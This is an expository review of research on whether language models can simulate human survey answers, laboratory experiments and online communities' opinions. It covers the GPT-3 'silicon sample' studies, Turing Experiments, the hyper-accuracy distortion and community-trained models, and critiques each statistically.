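When both sets of votes split evenly between the parties, the correlation r has a simple relation to the share of votes that match (with the arcsine in radians):

share matching = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.90 therefore means a match for about 86 people in 100. Votes in the survey did not split exactly evenly, but the formula comes within a percentage point of the actual figures for the whole sample. The table gives the tetrachoric correlation for several groups, with the share of matching votes in brackets. Leaners are people who call themselves independent but feel closer to one party.

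| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.90 (85%) | 0.92 (87%) | 0.94 (89%) |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) |
| Leaners | 0.90 (85%) | 0.93 (87%) | 0.95 (89%) |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 (74%) | 0.71 (74%) | 0.84 (82%) |
| Pure independents | 0.31 (59%) | 0.41 (62%) | 0.02 (53%) |
| High interest in politics | 0.95 (90%) | 0.97 (93%) | 0.97 (92%) |
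| Low interest in politics | 0.71 (74%) | 0.75 (75%) | 0.83 (81%) |

Even with a correlation of 0.90, GPT-3 got roughly one vote in seven wrong. High agreement can also be largely due to chance. GPT-3 matched 95 per cent of liberals' votes in 2016, but since nearly all liberals vote for Democrats, chance alone would have produced about 93 per cent. The supplement also reports Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 for a perfect match. For 2016 it was 0.73 in the whole sample and 0.25 among liberals.

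### Study 3: links between answers

Study 3 extended the work from votes to twelve questions from the 2016 survey, covering demographics, religion, patriotism, party, ideology and political behaviour. The team wrote out a participant's answers to eleven of them as an interview and had GPT-3 answer the twelfth. Repeating this for every question and all 4,270 participants took more than 50,000 prompts. In the analysis, they merged the questions on whether and how people had voted, leaving eleven variables, and kept only the roughly 1,780 participants with a full set of valid answers from both the survey and GPT-3.

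They measured the link between each pair of variables with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n · (k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the counts depart from what unrelated answers would produce, n is the number of people, and k is the number of options in the question with fewer options. V is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if the link is as strong as it can be. In the first section's hypothetical town, where 40 per cent of churchgoers and 80 per cent of everyone else wanted shops to open on Sundays, V between churchgoing and that opinion is 0.41.

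Argyle and colleagues computed V twice for every pair, once from human answers alone and once with GPT-3's answer replacing one of them. The human-only value minus the GPT-3 value averaged −0.026 (the journal version omits the minus sign), so GPT-3's links were very slightly too strong on average. They called the overall pattern "a stunning correspondence".

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this kind of mean, though, and individual pairs were off by as much as 0.24. Among real participants, churchgoing had almost no association with discussing politics (V = 0.01), but in GPT-3's answers the association was 0.14 or 0.18, depending on which of the two answers it had to supply. When GPT-3 had to supply a person's ideology, the association with churchgoing was too weak (V = 0.12, compared with 0.28 among real participants).

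The close match on age is also less impressive than it looks. The interview gave age in years, and if the team treated each year as a separate category, there were about 70 of them. With that many categories and only 1,780 people, V is around 0.20 even for unrelated variables. V between age and gender was 0.18 in the survey and 0.20 in GPT-3's answers, so both values look like noise. Pairs that involve age make up 20 of the 110 comparisons. Similar links between variables also don't guarantee similar overall shares of each answer. In the preprint's appendix, GPT-3's overall shares in Study 3 are far from the survey's.

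### How much came from party and ideology?

A backstory that contains "I am a strong Republican" makes the person's vote easy to guess. The training text links Republicans to Republican candidates so often that a model can complete the sentence without using anything else in the backstory. The results of Study 2 are consistent with GPT-3 doing this, since the correlation was almost perfect for strong partisans and lowest for pure independents, whose backstories pointed to neither party. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find pure independents hard to predict, because they are the most torn between the parties, the least informed and the least likely to vote. That is a fair defence of GPT-3's performance, but the high correlations are still weak evidence that GPT-3 had learned how age or religion relates to a vote. The three studies also don't compare GPT-3 with a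 simple rule that predicts the vote from party alone.

The supplement does contain a test that bears on this. The team repeated the 2016 predictions with parts of the backstory removed, and also with only one element left in. Party and ideology could each predict votes, party better than ideology, but no single element accounted for all of GPT-3's accuracy. State and political interest even lowered it slightly. With both party and ideology gone, the other eight elements together still predicted votes better than any single element did. (The team presumably meant any one of those eight, since party alone was a strong predictor.)

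This result is the study's best sign that GPT-3 had learned more than a link between party and candidate. We would expect it from the mixture formula, because each extra clue narrows down who could be writing. But GPT-3 could also have produced it by recalling news reports. Newspapers break down the vote by race, age and church attendance after every election, and a model that had learned these breakdowns separately could combine them. Also, several of the eight elements, such as patriotism and political interest, aren't strictly demographic.

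*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, a more recent study of Czech voting, goes further in leaving politics out of its descriptions of people. It compared four models' predictions for different sociodemographic profiles, and education and age had the largest effects in all four. The predicted vote shares also reproduced the two main blocs of Czech politics, the SPOLU and PirSTAN alliances on one side and the parties ANO and SPD on the other, although the models had no access to electoral statistics. So models can produce realistic political patterns without being told anyone's party, though the study's own explanation, as the previous section noted, is close to saying that the models recall reports.

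The 2020 election is a more direct test of recall. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it included no reports of how people voted in 2020, yet the whole-sample correlation of 0.94 was the highest of the three years. GPT-3 could still have recalled reports of earlier elections, which would have worked almost as well because Donald Trump was on the ballot in both 2016 and 2020 and most Americans stick with their party. For pure independents, whose votes GPT-3 could not simply infer from a party, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.02.

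The 2012 and 2016 results don't rule out the possibility that GPT-3 had seen the survey data in training. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which repeated Study 2 with newer models, warned that the 2016 survey data might have leaked into their training text, and added a 2025 German election to avoid this problem.

The team also tested other models on the same votes. The largest models did very well, but one with only 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) nearly matched GPT-3, which has about thirty times as many. Since a much smaller model can predict votes almost as well, the task probably depends on a fairly small number of strong links, the most obvious being between a voter's party and the candidate they choose.

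### Would other settings have given the same result?

Anyone who builds a silicon sample has to choose a model, write a prompt and decide how much to include about each person. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, re-ran Study 3 to find out how much these choices matter. The re-run used 500 of the survey's participants and 66 combinations of settings. The combinations differed in four ways:

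- the model (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini or Llama 3.3)
- the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens, or for GPT-5 mini the amount of reasoning before the answer
- the layout of the prompt (the original interview, a short narrative or bullet points)
- the information about the person (everything available, or a reduced profile without party, ideology, votes or patriotism)

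Only 53 of the 66 combinations produced enough usable answers for a full comparison, in part because some models refused to guess people's gender, age or race. For each of the 53, Cummins correlated the human values of Cramér's V with the simulated ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated links rose and fell exactly in step with the human ones. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Researchers making equally defensible choices could therefore have reported either success or failure, depending on which combination they picked.

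The original GPT-3 data matched the human data rather well compared with data from newer models. Their correlation with the human pattern was 0.72, better than the median. The mean absolute difference between their values of V and the human ones was 0.05, compared with 0.08 for the best of the 53 combinations. But all the newer models had been through post-training and GPT-3 had not, which may explain the gap better than anything the Brigham Young team did well.

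In Cummins's results, five of the ten best combinations used the reduced profile, so political labels in the prompt seem to matter less for recovering the general pattern of links between answers than for predicting votes.

Good settings did not carry over from one task to another. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the re-run of Study 3 but ranked at only the 27th percentile in a separate experiment. That experiment tested whether 252 combinations of settings could reproduce the correlation between belief in a just world and a preference for white over black Americans, which was 0.26 among 85 real people. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination gave 0.24, but lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the correlation to 0.00, and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18.

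Some of this scatter is expected with only 85 people. When Cummins split the real participants into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, close to the simulated samples' typical error of 0.26. Still, the sensitivity to settings is a problem for anyone who treats a model's output as a direct reading of what it has learned about a group. It doesn't show that the model has learned nothing, because the coin-flip test by Meister and colleagues showed that even a model given the right number can fail to produce it when asked in the wrong way.

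### The same method with a newer model

GPT-3 is now very old, and its successors are far more capable at most things. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested GPT-5.4 on 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey. The questions covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as theft, divorce and euthanasia can be justified. Each persona contained 14 facts, including age, religion, ethnicity, home language, education and social class, but no party or ideology.

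Lam and colleagues mainly wanted to compare two ways of asking. In slow sampling, which the Brigham Young team used, the researcher gives the model one question or a small block of questions, then starts afresh for the next. In fast sampling, a single prompt contains the whole questionnaire. Lam and colleagues simulated every participant 30 times by each method. Fast sampling took about 3 seconds per simulated person instead of 20, cost half as much, and was no less accurate. Average answers differed from the real ones by 0.37 standard deviations with fast sampling and 0.40 with slow (the standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average).

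Both methods failed badly to reproduce that spread. The simulated Singaporeans' answers had less than a quarter of the standard deviation of the real ones. All of the simulated Singaporeans answered that theft is never justifiable and agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better life. Most real Singaporeans leaned the same way, but far from all of them did. The exception was homosexuality, on which opinion in Singapore is openly divided, and where the simulated answers kept about two-thirds of the real spread.

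The links between opinions were also less accurate. Lam and colleagues compared simulated and human values of Cramér's V much as Cummins had done, excluding questions that all the simulated people answered the same way. For the moral questions, the correlation was 0.57 with slow sampling and 0.69 with fast sampling, but for the immigration questions it was only 0.28 and 0.42, respectively.

These results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-3, because the country, the questions and the type of model changed as well as the personas. But they test more closely than Study 2 whether a model can give the opinions of people like a given person when it is told that person's background but not their political label. On many questions, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer for nearly every persona.

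## What did the Microsoft study of simulated experiments find?

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked models similar to GPT-3 how people behave in laboratory experiments, whereas the Brigham Young team asked GPT-3 how people vote and what they think. Kalai worked at Microsoft Research, and the three researchers posted a first version of the paper in 2022.

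### Turing Experiments

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. A machine can pass by imitating just one person, who can be someone easy to imitate. Aher and colleagues mention an early program that did surprisingly well by posing as a 13-year-old troublemaker. We therefore learn little from a pass about which people and behaviours a machine can simulate.

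In a Turing Experiment, a program uses a language model to simulate a whole sample of participants in a study. The researcher supplies details of the participants and the experimental conditions, and the program produces a written record of what each simulated participant did. The researcher then compares these records with the results from real people. Aher and colleagues call any consistent difference a distortion. Ideally, neither the program nor the model's training data should contain results from the experiment, because the model might repeat them. Aher and colleagues concede that this is hard to guarantee for a model that someone else trained on a huge collection of text.

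The simulated participants differed only in title and surname. The team took 100 surnames from each of five racial groups in the 2010 US census, choosing common names for which at least 90 per cent of bearers reported belonging to that group. Combining these 500 surnames with "Mr." and "Ms." gave 1,000 names, such as Ms. Huang and Mr. Wagner.

Most prompts ended just before the participant's decision and allowed a fixed set of completions, such as "accept" and "reject". The sum of the probabilities that the model assigns to these completions is the validity rate, Z:

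Z = p(accept | prompt) + p(reject | prompt)

Dividing each probability by Z gives the probability of each simulated decision. If a model assigns 0.57 to "accept" and 0.38 to "reject", then Z is 0.95 and the simulated participant accepts with probability 0.57/0.95 = 0.60. A low Z means that the model assigns much of the probability to other continuations, so the prompt is probably unclear. The team reworded each prompt until Z was close to 1, without looking at the outcomes, before running the full experiment. This kept them from picking whichever wording gave the result they wanted. But it doesn't show how much another wording with an equally high validity rate would have changed the result, and Cummins's re-runs suggest that the change might have been large.

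### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real people often turn down unfair ones. Aher and colleagues ran 10,000 pairs of names through all eleven whole-dollar offers on five OpenAI models. In four models, the size of the offer had almost no effect on the response. Two of these nearly always accepted, and one nearly always rejected. The largest model, text-davinci-002, followed the human pattern closely. Its simulated responders rarely accepted offers of $0 or $1 and almost always accepted $5 or more.

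The titles made a large difference. Men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, but women accepted the same offer from a man only about 20 per cent of the time. When both people had the same title, acceptance rates were similar for men and women. Pairs that agreed on $2 unusually often also tended to agree on $3 unusually often, with correlations above 0.9 between offers from $1 to $4. Aher and colleagues took this consistency as evidence that names can stand for different individuals, although the gap between titles could account for much of it.

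Because only the names differed between prompts, the effect shows that text-davinci-002 had learned a demographic correlation, but not that the correlation is true of people. The team linked the result to the "chivalry" reported in *Chivalry and Solidarity in Ultimatum Games* (Eckel and Grossman, 2001), where people were more likely to accept an offer from a woman. But the women in that experiment were also more likely than the men to accept a given offer, and pairs of women almost always agreed. In the simulation, women were less willing than men to accept $2, and pairs of women agreed no more often than pairs of men. Aher and colleagues acknowledge that other human studies of gender in this game have produced conflicting results.

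The prompt is a third-person account that ends "Ms. Huang decides to", so the model is predicting what a narrator would write about Ms. Huang. The gap may therefore come from how fiction and commentary portray men and women, which would make it outsider description. The effect may also be specific to one model. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's small Gemma-7B play the game as Joseph or Kelly. Average offers were between 46 and 48 per cent of the pot in every pairing, and responders of both genders accepted almost any positive offer.

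### Garden paths and electric shocks

The second experiment used garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. An example is "While Jim bathed the child that was blond and pudgy giggled with delight." A comma after "bathed" removes the difficulty. The simulated participants judged 24 such sentences and the same sentences with commas added. Participants simulated with text-davinci-002 were consistently more likely to call the garden-path version ungrammatical, as expected from the human evidence. The smaller models showed a weaker difference or called nearly everything ungrammatical.

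The third was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner is an actor and receives no shocks. At 300 volts he pounds on the wall and stops answering. The model wrote each of the participant's actions as free text, and the same model, given a second prompt, classified the action as obedient or not. If the participant refused, the program added one of Milgram's scripted demands to continue.

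Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65 per cent). With so few real participants, chance could easily explain the difference. The timing also matched Milgram's: 23 of the 25 simulated participants who stopped did so after the learner began pounding on the wall. In one record, the participant pressed a red stop button that the model had invented.

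### Hyper-accuracy

The last experiment was about the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the middle of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even though most individual guesses are far off. Aher and colleagues put ten general-knowledge questions to 1,500 simulated participants, this time including some with the title "Mx.". The prompt told participants to guess if they were unsure. Earlier research had collected real people's answers to five of the questions. The table gives the median answer, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets. "Base GPT-3" is the largest version without post-training, and text-davinci-003 is a later model with post-training.

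| Question | Correct answer | People | Base GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

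With text-davinci-003, at least half of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to each of the ten questions. ChatGPT did the same, and GPT-4 differed only in rounding the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion. They suspected that post-training caused it, because developers train assistants to be truthful and the distortion grew from one version of GPT-3 to the next. They could not confirm this because OpenAI had not published the details of that training.

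Pretraining might also contribute. Web pages that mention the melting point of aluminium nearly always give the correct figure, so a model that has learned it may predict it no matter whom it is simulating. Base GPT-3's wide spread is also weaker evidence of good simulation than it looks, because the model may not have learned the answers. It answered that a typical piano has 61 keys (it has 88) and that a dog has 16 chromosomes (it has 78).

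### Had the models read about the experiments?

The training text almost certainly described all these experiments, so Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of three of them, but not of the Ultimatum Game. They wrote 24 new garden-path sentences and five of the ten general-knowledge questions. They also replaced Milgram's shocks with a supposed study of sleepy drivers, in which the participant "submerges" the driver to wake him up when he drives dangerously. The main findings held in each case, and 75 of 100 participants again obeyed to the end. The new wording rules out copying of the original text. But a model that had learned from Milgram's experiment that most people obey could apply this to the drivers too, and the team admits that the two scenarios are similar at their core.

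Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, separated behaviour from recognition more sharply by telling models which experiment they were in. The test adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same plainly wrong answer about the lengths of lines and about 37 per cent of people's answers then follow theirs. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, it conformed 83 per cent of the time, often stating the right answer before overriding it. With invented symbols in place of lines, the named version produced 39 per cent, almost the human rate. A researcher who had run only that version would have reported an excellent match. (Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the name.)

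Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the payoffs of the Ultimatum Game. A responder who rejected an offer from a pot of 100 points now received 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one of twelve open-weight models set its threshold at 40, and it was the only one trained to reason. Another model, Qwen3-32B, began rejecting offers of 30 or less but still accepted 33 and 37. People reject offers at close to that level in the ordinary game, which suggests that the model was remembering a published finding rather than working out the new payoffs. In the ordinary game, only one of the twelve models made offers that matched the human average of 40 per cent. All twelve models were small by current standards, with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

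*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models rejected more offers after a prompt meant to induce sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper raises the same possibility for this subtler result, noting that published summaries of the game describe these effects.

Aher and colleagues thought that surveys might be easier to simulate than experiments. They argued that internet text strongly reflects correlations between political opinions and demographic traits, while people's actions sometimes contradict their answers to questions. This supports the view that the success with votes depended on well-documented links between traits and opinions. Good results in experiments can't simply be credited to knowledge of those links, because a typical experiment compares two conditions and looks for an effect that most kinds of people show. A model could reproduce that effect without any information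 about group differences.

### Later simulations

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* reports that when Cui and colleagues replicated a larger collection of experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions matter more for this question because a difference in how two groups respond to the same treatment is an interaction. GPT-4 also tended to exaggerate effects and sometimes produced effects where the original study had found none.

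In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) chose 12 classic studies and scored only hypotheses that later human research had supported. They tested ten models, mostly small or inexpensive ones such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Among the simulated effects in the right direction, 54 per cent were less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones.

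The same team varied how much information the model received about each participant. When the model was already instructed to act as a human participant, adding age, gender and education raised agreement with the human conclusions by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a life story made no difference on average. Demographic details helped much less here than party and ideology helped in predicting votes in the Brigham Young study, as one would expect if most of these experimental effects vary little between groups.

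Field experiments test people in everyday settings, for example by giving some families housing vouchers and tracking their employment. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 such experiments. The model was given a description of each experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. This is closer to estimation than to emulation, because the model did not simulate participants. It was right 78 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, but guessing without ever choosing "no relationship" would probably do better, because published papers usually report effects. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent on 71 per cent of the conclusions and close to zero on 18 per cent. The failures were concentrated in experiments on ethnicity,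 social norms and ethical dilemmas, where knowledge of particular groups is likely to matter most. Predictions of unpublished experiments are better evidence that a model is not just recalling published results.

### Does hyper-accuracy persist?

Much newer models also answered more accurately than the people they were simulating. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The prompt told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes. The pupils answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 97 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5 per cent. The models' scores were bunched so tightly near the top that random guessing came closer to the pupils' spread of scores than any model did.

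Larger models simulate people better on some measures but not on others. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reproduced the human finding in three of nine operations management experiments, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so in seven. But in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), GPT-4.1 Nano did better than the larger GPT-4.1, and extended reasoning did not improve GPT-5's results. A more capable model may answer like an unusually careful person, whereas people often neglect online security because it gets in the way of what they are trying to do.

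Bose found a related gap with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. On an index where 0 means the number has no influence and 1 means the estimate moves fully with it, people score about 0.49. Gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on facts it had learned and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. The model either had learned the answer or relied almost entirely on the number in the prompt, whereas people often know a little and adjust from the number they saw.

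Simulated participants can also agree too much without being accurate. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) simulated groups discussing a logic puzzle and found that they reached identical final answers more often than human groups did, and that these answers were usually wrong. The error went the other way on a subjective task with no correct answer, where the simulated groups agreed less than people did.

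Limiting the information a model can use seems to work better than asking it to pretend. Balog and Bakken had the model first extract a small number of statements from the text, to mimic a child's limited working memory, and then answer from those statements alone. This brought the simulated scores significantly closer to the real pupils' scores.

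## Can a model reproduce the views of one online community?

The studies described so far simulated people from their traits, or from only a title and a surname. The members of an online community such as a subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums, may have little in common demographically, and pollsters rarely survey them. But they write a lot of text that can end up in pretraining data. Researchers can estimate their views by training a model further on the community's text, or by naming the community to a general model and relying on what it learned in pretraining.

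These two routes test different parts of the mixture formula, in which a prediction depends on the model's estimate of who is writing and on what such people tend to write. A model trained on one community's text doesn't need to infer who is writing, because all its new training data comes from that community. A general model must connect a name such as "r/Parenting" with the right people and have learned their opinions separately from everyone else's.

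### Training on a community's text

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) took the first route in *CommunityLM*, using GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019. They counted Twitter users as committed Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as committed Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The Republican threshold was lower because there were fewer Republicans on Twitter. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by the Democrats and another on the same number by the Republicans. The tweets stopped on 10 April 2020, the day the American National Election Studies began a survey in which 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups on a scale from 0 to 100.

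For each name on the list, both models completed the phrase "X is the" 1,000 times. A separate program scored each completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the average was the model's rating. With a slightly different phrase about Anthony Fauci, a prominent government adviser on the pandemic, "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" and the Republican model's was "liar". Jiang and colleagues then used the two ratings to predict which party liked each person or group better. Averaged over five training runs, the predictions were right for 97 per cent of the items, compared with 70 per cent for always answering "Democrats".

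This is a coarse test, since only the direction of each difference counts. A much simpler method did nearly as well: averaging the sentiment of the real tweets that mentioned each surname or group gave the right answer for 28 of the 30 items. The models may not have been doing anything very different, because about two-thirds of their completions already appeared in the training tweets. Pretraining did help somewhat, since models trained from scratch on the tweets alone scored at most 91 per cent.

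Jiang and colleagues also tried the second route, starting prompts to Curie, a version of GPT-3 with no extra training, with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". Curie scored between 83 and 93 per cent, depending on the rest of the prompt. For these two groups, which people write about constantly, using a label therefore worked almost as well as training on millions of members' tweets.

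In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) used text that a group reads instead of text that it writes. They started with BERT, an early model that fills in missing words and was trained only on Wikipedia and books. They trained each copy of it further on a week of coronavirus coverage from one outlet (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio), typically a few hundred articles. Each copy then filled in blanks in sentences based on survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". Chu and colleagues divided the probability that the copy gave each answer by the probability that the original BERT gave it, so that the score reflected the effect of the news coverage.

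They compared these scores with the answers that each outlet's audience gave in Pew surveys between March and June 2020. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without any news. The 0.46 figure pools all questions and outlets, so part of it may come from what every outlet reported that week rather than from differences between audiences.

A second test, on consumer confidence, gave an overall correlation of only 0.10, but the result varied widely by question. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how the national economy had changed and negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed. This makes sense because newspapers cover the national economy every day but don't cover individual readers' finances.

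In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) assembled six text collections of about the same size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, with one each from news sites and Reddit. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, separately on each collection. They then scored the resulting models on the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to give a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score, where higher means more conservative, from 2.97 to −3.03.

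That was an unusually large shift. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. Left-leaning text generally pushed models to the left, and right-leaning text pushed them to the right. Models trained on text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 mostly ended up further from the centre than those trained on earlier text. Training on more text and making more passes through it did not make the models' views extreme. Feng and colleagues had no survey of the forums' members, so their results show which way the text pushed a model but not whether the model's views ended up matching the members'.

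Models also pick up a community's attitudes to outsiders from its text. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*, training on partisan data made models' output roughly five times more hostile to outsiders in general.

### Why this is causal evidence

Studies that compare a finished model with a poll cannot show where the model's opinions came from. GPT-3's portrayal of Republicans could have come from Republicans' own posts, Democrats' posts about them or newspaper reports of exit polls, and outside researchers cannot repeat its pretraining with one of these left out. In the studies above, the researchers chose the training text themselves. The two copies of GPT-2 started out identical and received the same prompts and scoring, so their output about Fauci differed because one had trained on Democrats' tweets and the other on Republicans'.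 A quirk of the scoring would have affected both copies, so it can't easily explain why they differed in the same direction as the two parties.

These experiments are therefore the most direct evidence that a community's text reflects its opinions and that a model trained to predict the text picks them up. They do not show which sentences the models learned those opinions from. Partisans tweet about polls and their opponents as well as their own views, and when Chu and colleagues traced which Fox News sentences were relevant to a survey question, one of them was a report of a poll. Chu and colleagues also caution that they did not measure whether news changes people's minds. Many people choose an outlet because they already agree with it, and a model trained on that outlet would match its audience whether or not the outlet had shaped their views.

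The models also never had to infer who was writing. In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, a community's posts are a tiny, unlabelled part of trillions of tokens. To test whether a model can still associate those posts with the community, researchers have to prompt it with the community's name and examine its output.

### Naming the community

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with Care*, did this with a benchmark called CARE. It covers 207 subreddits and 2,166 news articles about the coronavirus that their members discussed in 2020. For each post linking to an article, the team took up to five of the most upvoted direct replies, which gave 9,947 real reactions. Two versions of Google's Gemini then wrote one comment per post under each of three conditions:

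- *Blind.* The prompt contained the headline and the first 500 characters of the article.
- *Named.* The prompt also gave the name of the subreddit.
- *Named with reasoning.* The prompt added the subreddit's description of itself and told the model to analyse the community and the article before writing.

Wen and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the tone of every real and simulated comment with one adjective, such as "weary" or "sarcastic". Human checkers accepted about 96 per cent of a sample of these labels. The researchers grouped the adjectives into positive, negative, and neutral or mixed attitudes.

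The researchers first compared whole communities. For each subreddit, they averaged the attitudes over all posts and checked whether the subreddits with the most favourable real comments also had the most favourable simulated ones. Naming the subreddit brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's profiles much closer to the real ones. The simulations also better reflected how varied each community's tones were and which communities sounded alike. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more gradually and did best with the reasoning prompt.

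The results for single posts were much weaker. The table gives the share of simulated comments with the right attitude (the hit rate) and the rank correlation, which is high if the posts with the most favourable real reactions also got the most favourable simulated ones. The last two rows show the most upvoted real comment on each post and a tone chosen at random, for comparison.

| Source of the comment | Hit rate | Rank correlation | Sarcastic comments |
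|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blind | 0.63 | 0.27 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, named | 0.62 | 0.31 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, named with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind | 0.59 | 0.13 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, named | 0.63 | 0.34 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, named with reasoning | 0.62 | 0.31 | 23% |
| Most upvoted real comment | 0.68 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Random tone | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0% |

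Gemini 3.1 Pro's hit rate rose only from 0.59 to 0.63, the same rate Gemini 2.5 Pro had achieved without any information about the community. Its rank correlation rose more, from 0.13 to 0.34, but it had started unusually low. Both models also remained too negative about stories the real community had not received badly.

Sarcasm is an example of the problem. About 22 per cent of the real comments were sarcastic, and the reasoning prompt brought both models almost exactly to that level. Yet the simulated comments matched the tone of a real reaction to the same post less often than with the name alone (31 per cent of the time instead of 34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), so the models were using sarcasm in the wrong places.

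Naming the subreddit also did not help every community. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved the match in tone for 95 subreddits and worsened it for 75. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it worsened the match for slightly more subreddits than it improved. From the blind prompt to the reasoning prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's match improved for 88 subreddits and worsened for 88. Wen and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness between communities, which it may be. But there were only about eleven posts per subreddit, so chance alone would raise or lower the scores of many subreddits.

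### Knowing a community's temperament

Models can match a community's overall profile better than its reactions to single events, partly because the overall proportions can be right even when many individual predictions are wrong. In the first section's hypothetical town, a model could match the churchgoers' overall split and still be wrong about nearly half of them. Similarly, a model that has learned only how often a forum reacts negatively can reproduce the forum's profile over many stories but will often mispredict its reaction to a single story.

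Members also disagree with each other. The most upvoted real comment had the right attitude only 68 per cent of the time, even though it was one of the reactions that defined the right answer. No single comment can represent a divided thread, so Gemini's rank correlation could hardly have been close to 1. It was 0.34, which should be judged against the real comment's 0.57 and is still considerably lower.

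The name most likely gives the model a community's temperament (how cheerful, angry or sarcastic it usually is) but much less of what its members would think about a particular piece of news. Wen and colleagues give an example in which the model followed the obvious hints about a community while the real members took a more realistic and negative view. A model can learn a temperament without seeing many of the members' posts. The name r/UpliftingNews, which appears in one of the prompts, practically describes the forum's tone, and outsiders write about the reputations of other forums. Good profiles are therefore only weak evidence of author inference. The same caution applies to the survey studies, because a poll result is also an average, and a model could match it with the same shallow knowledge.

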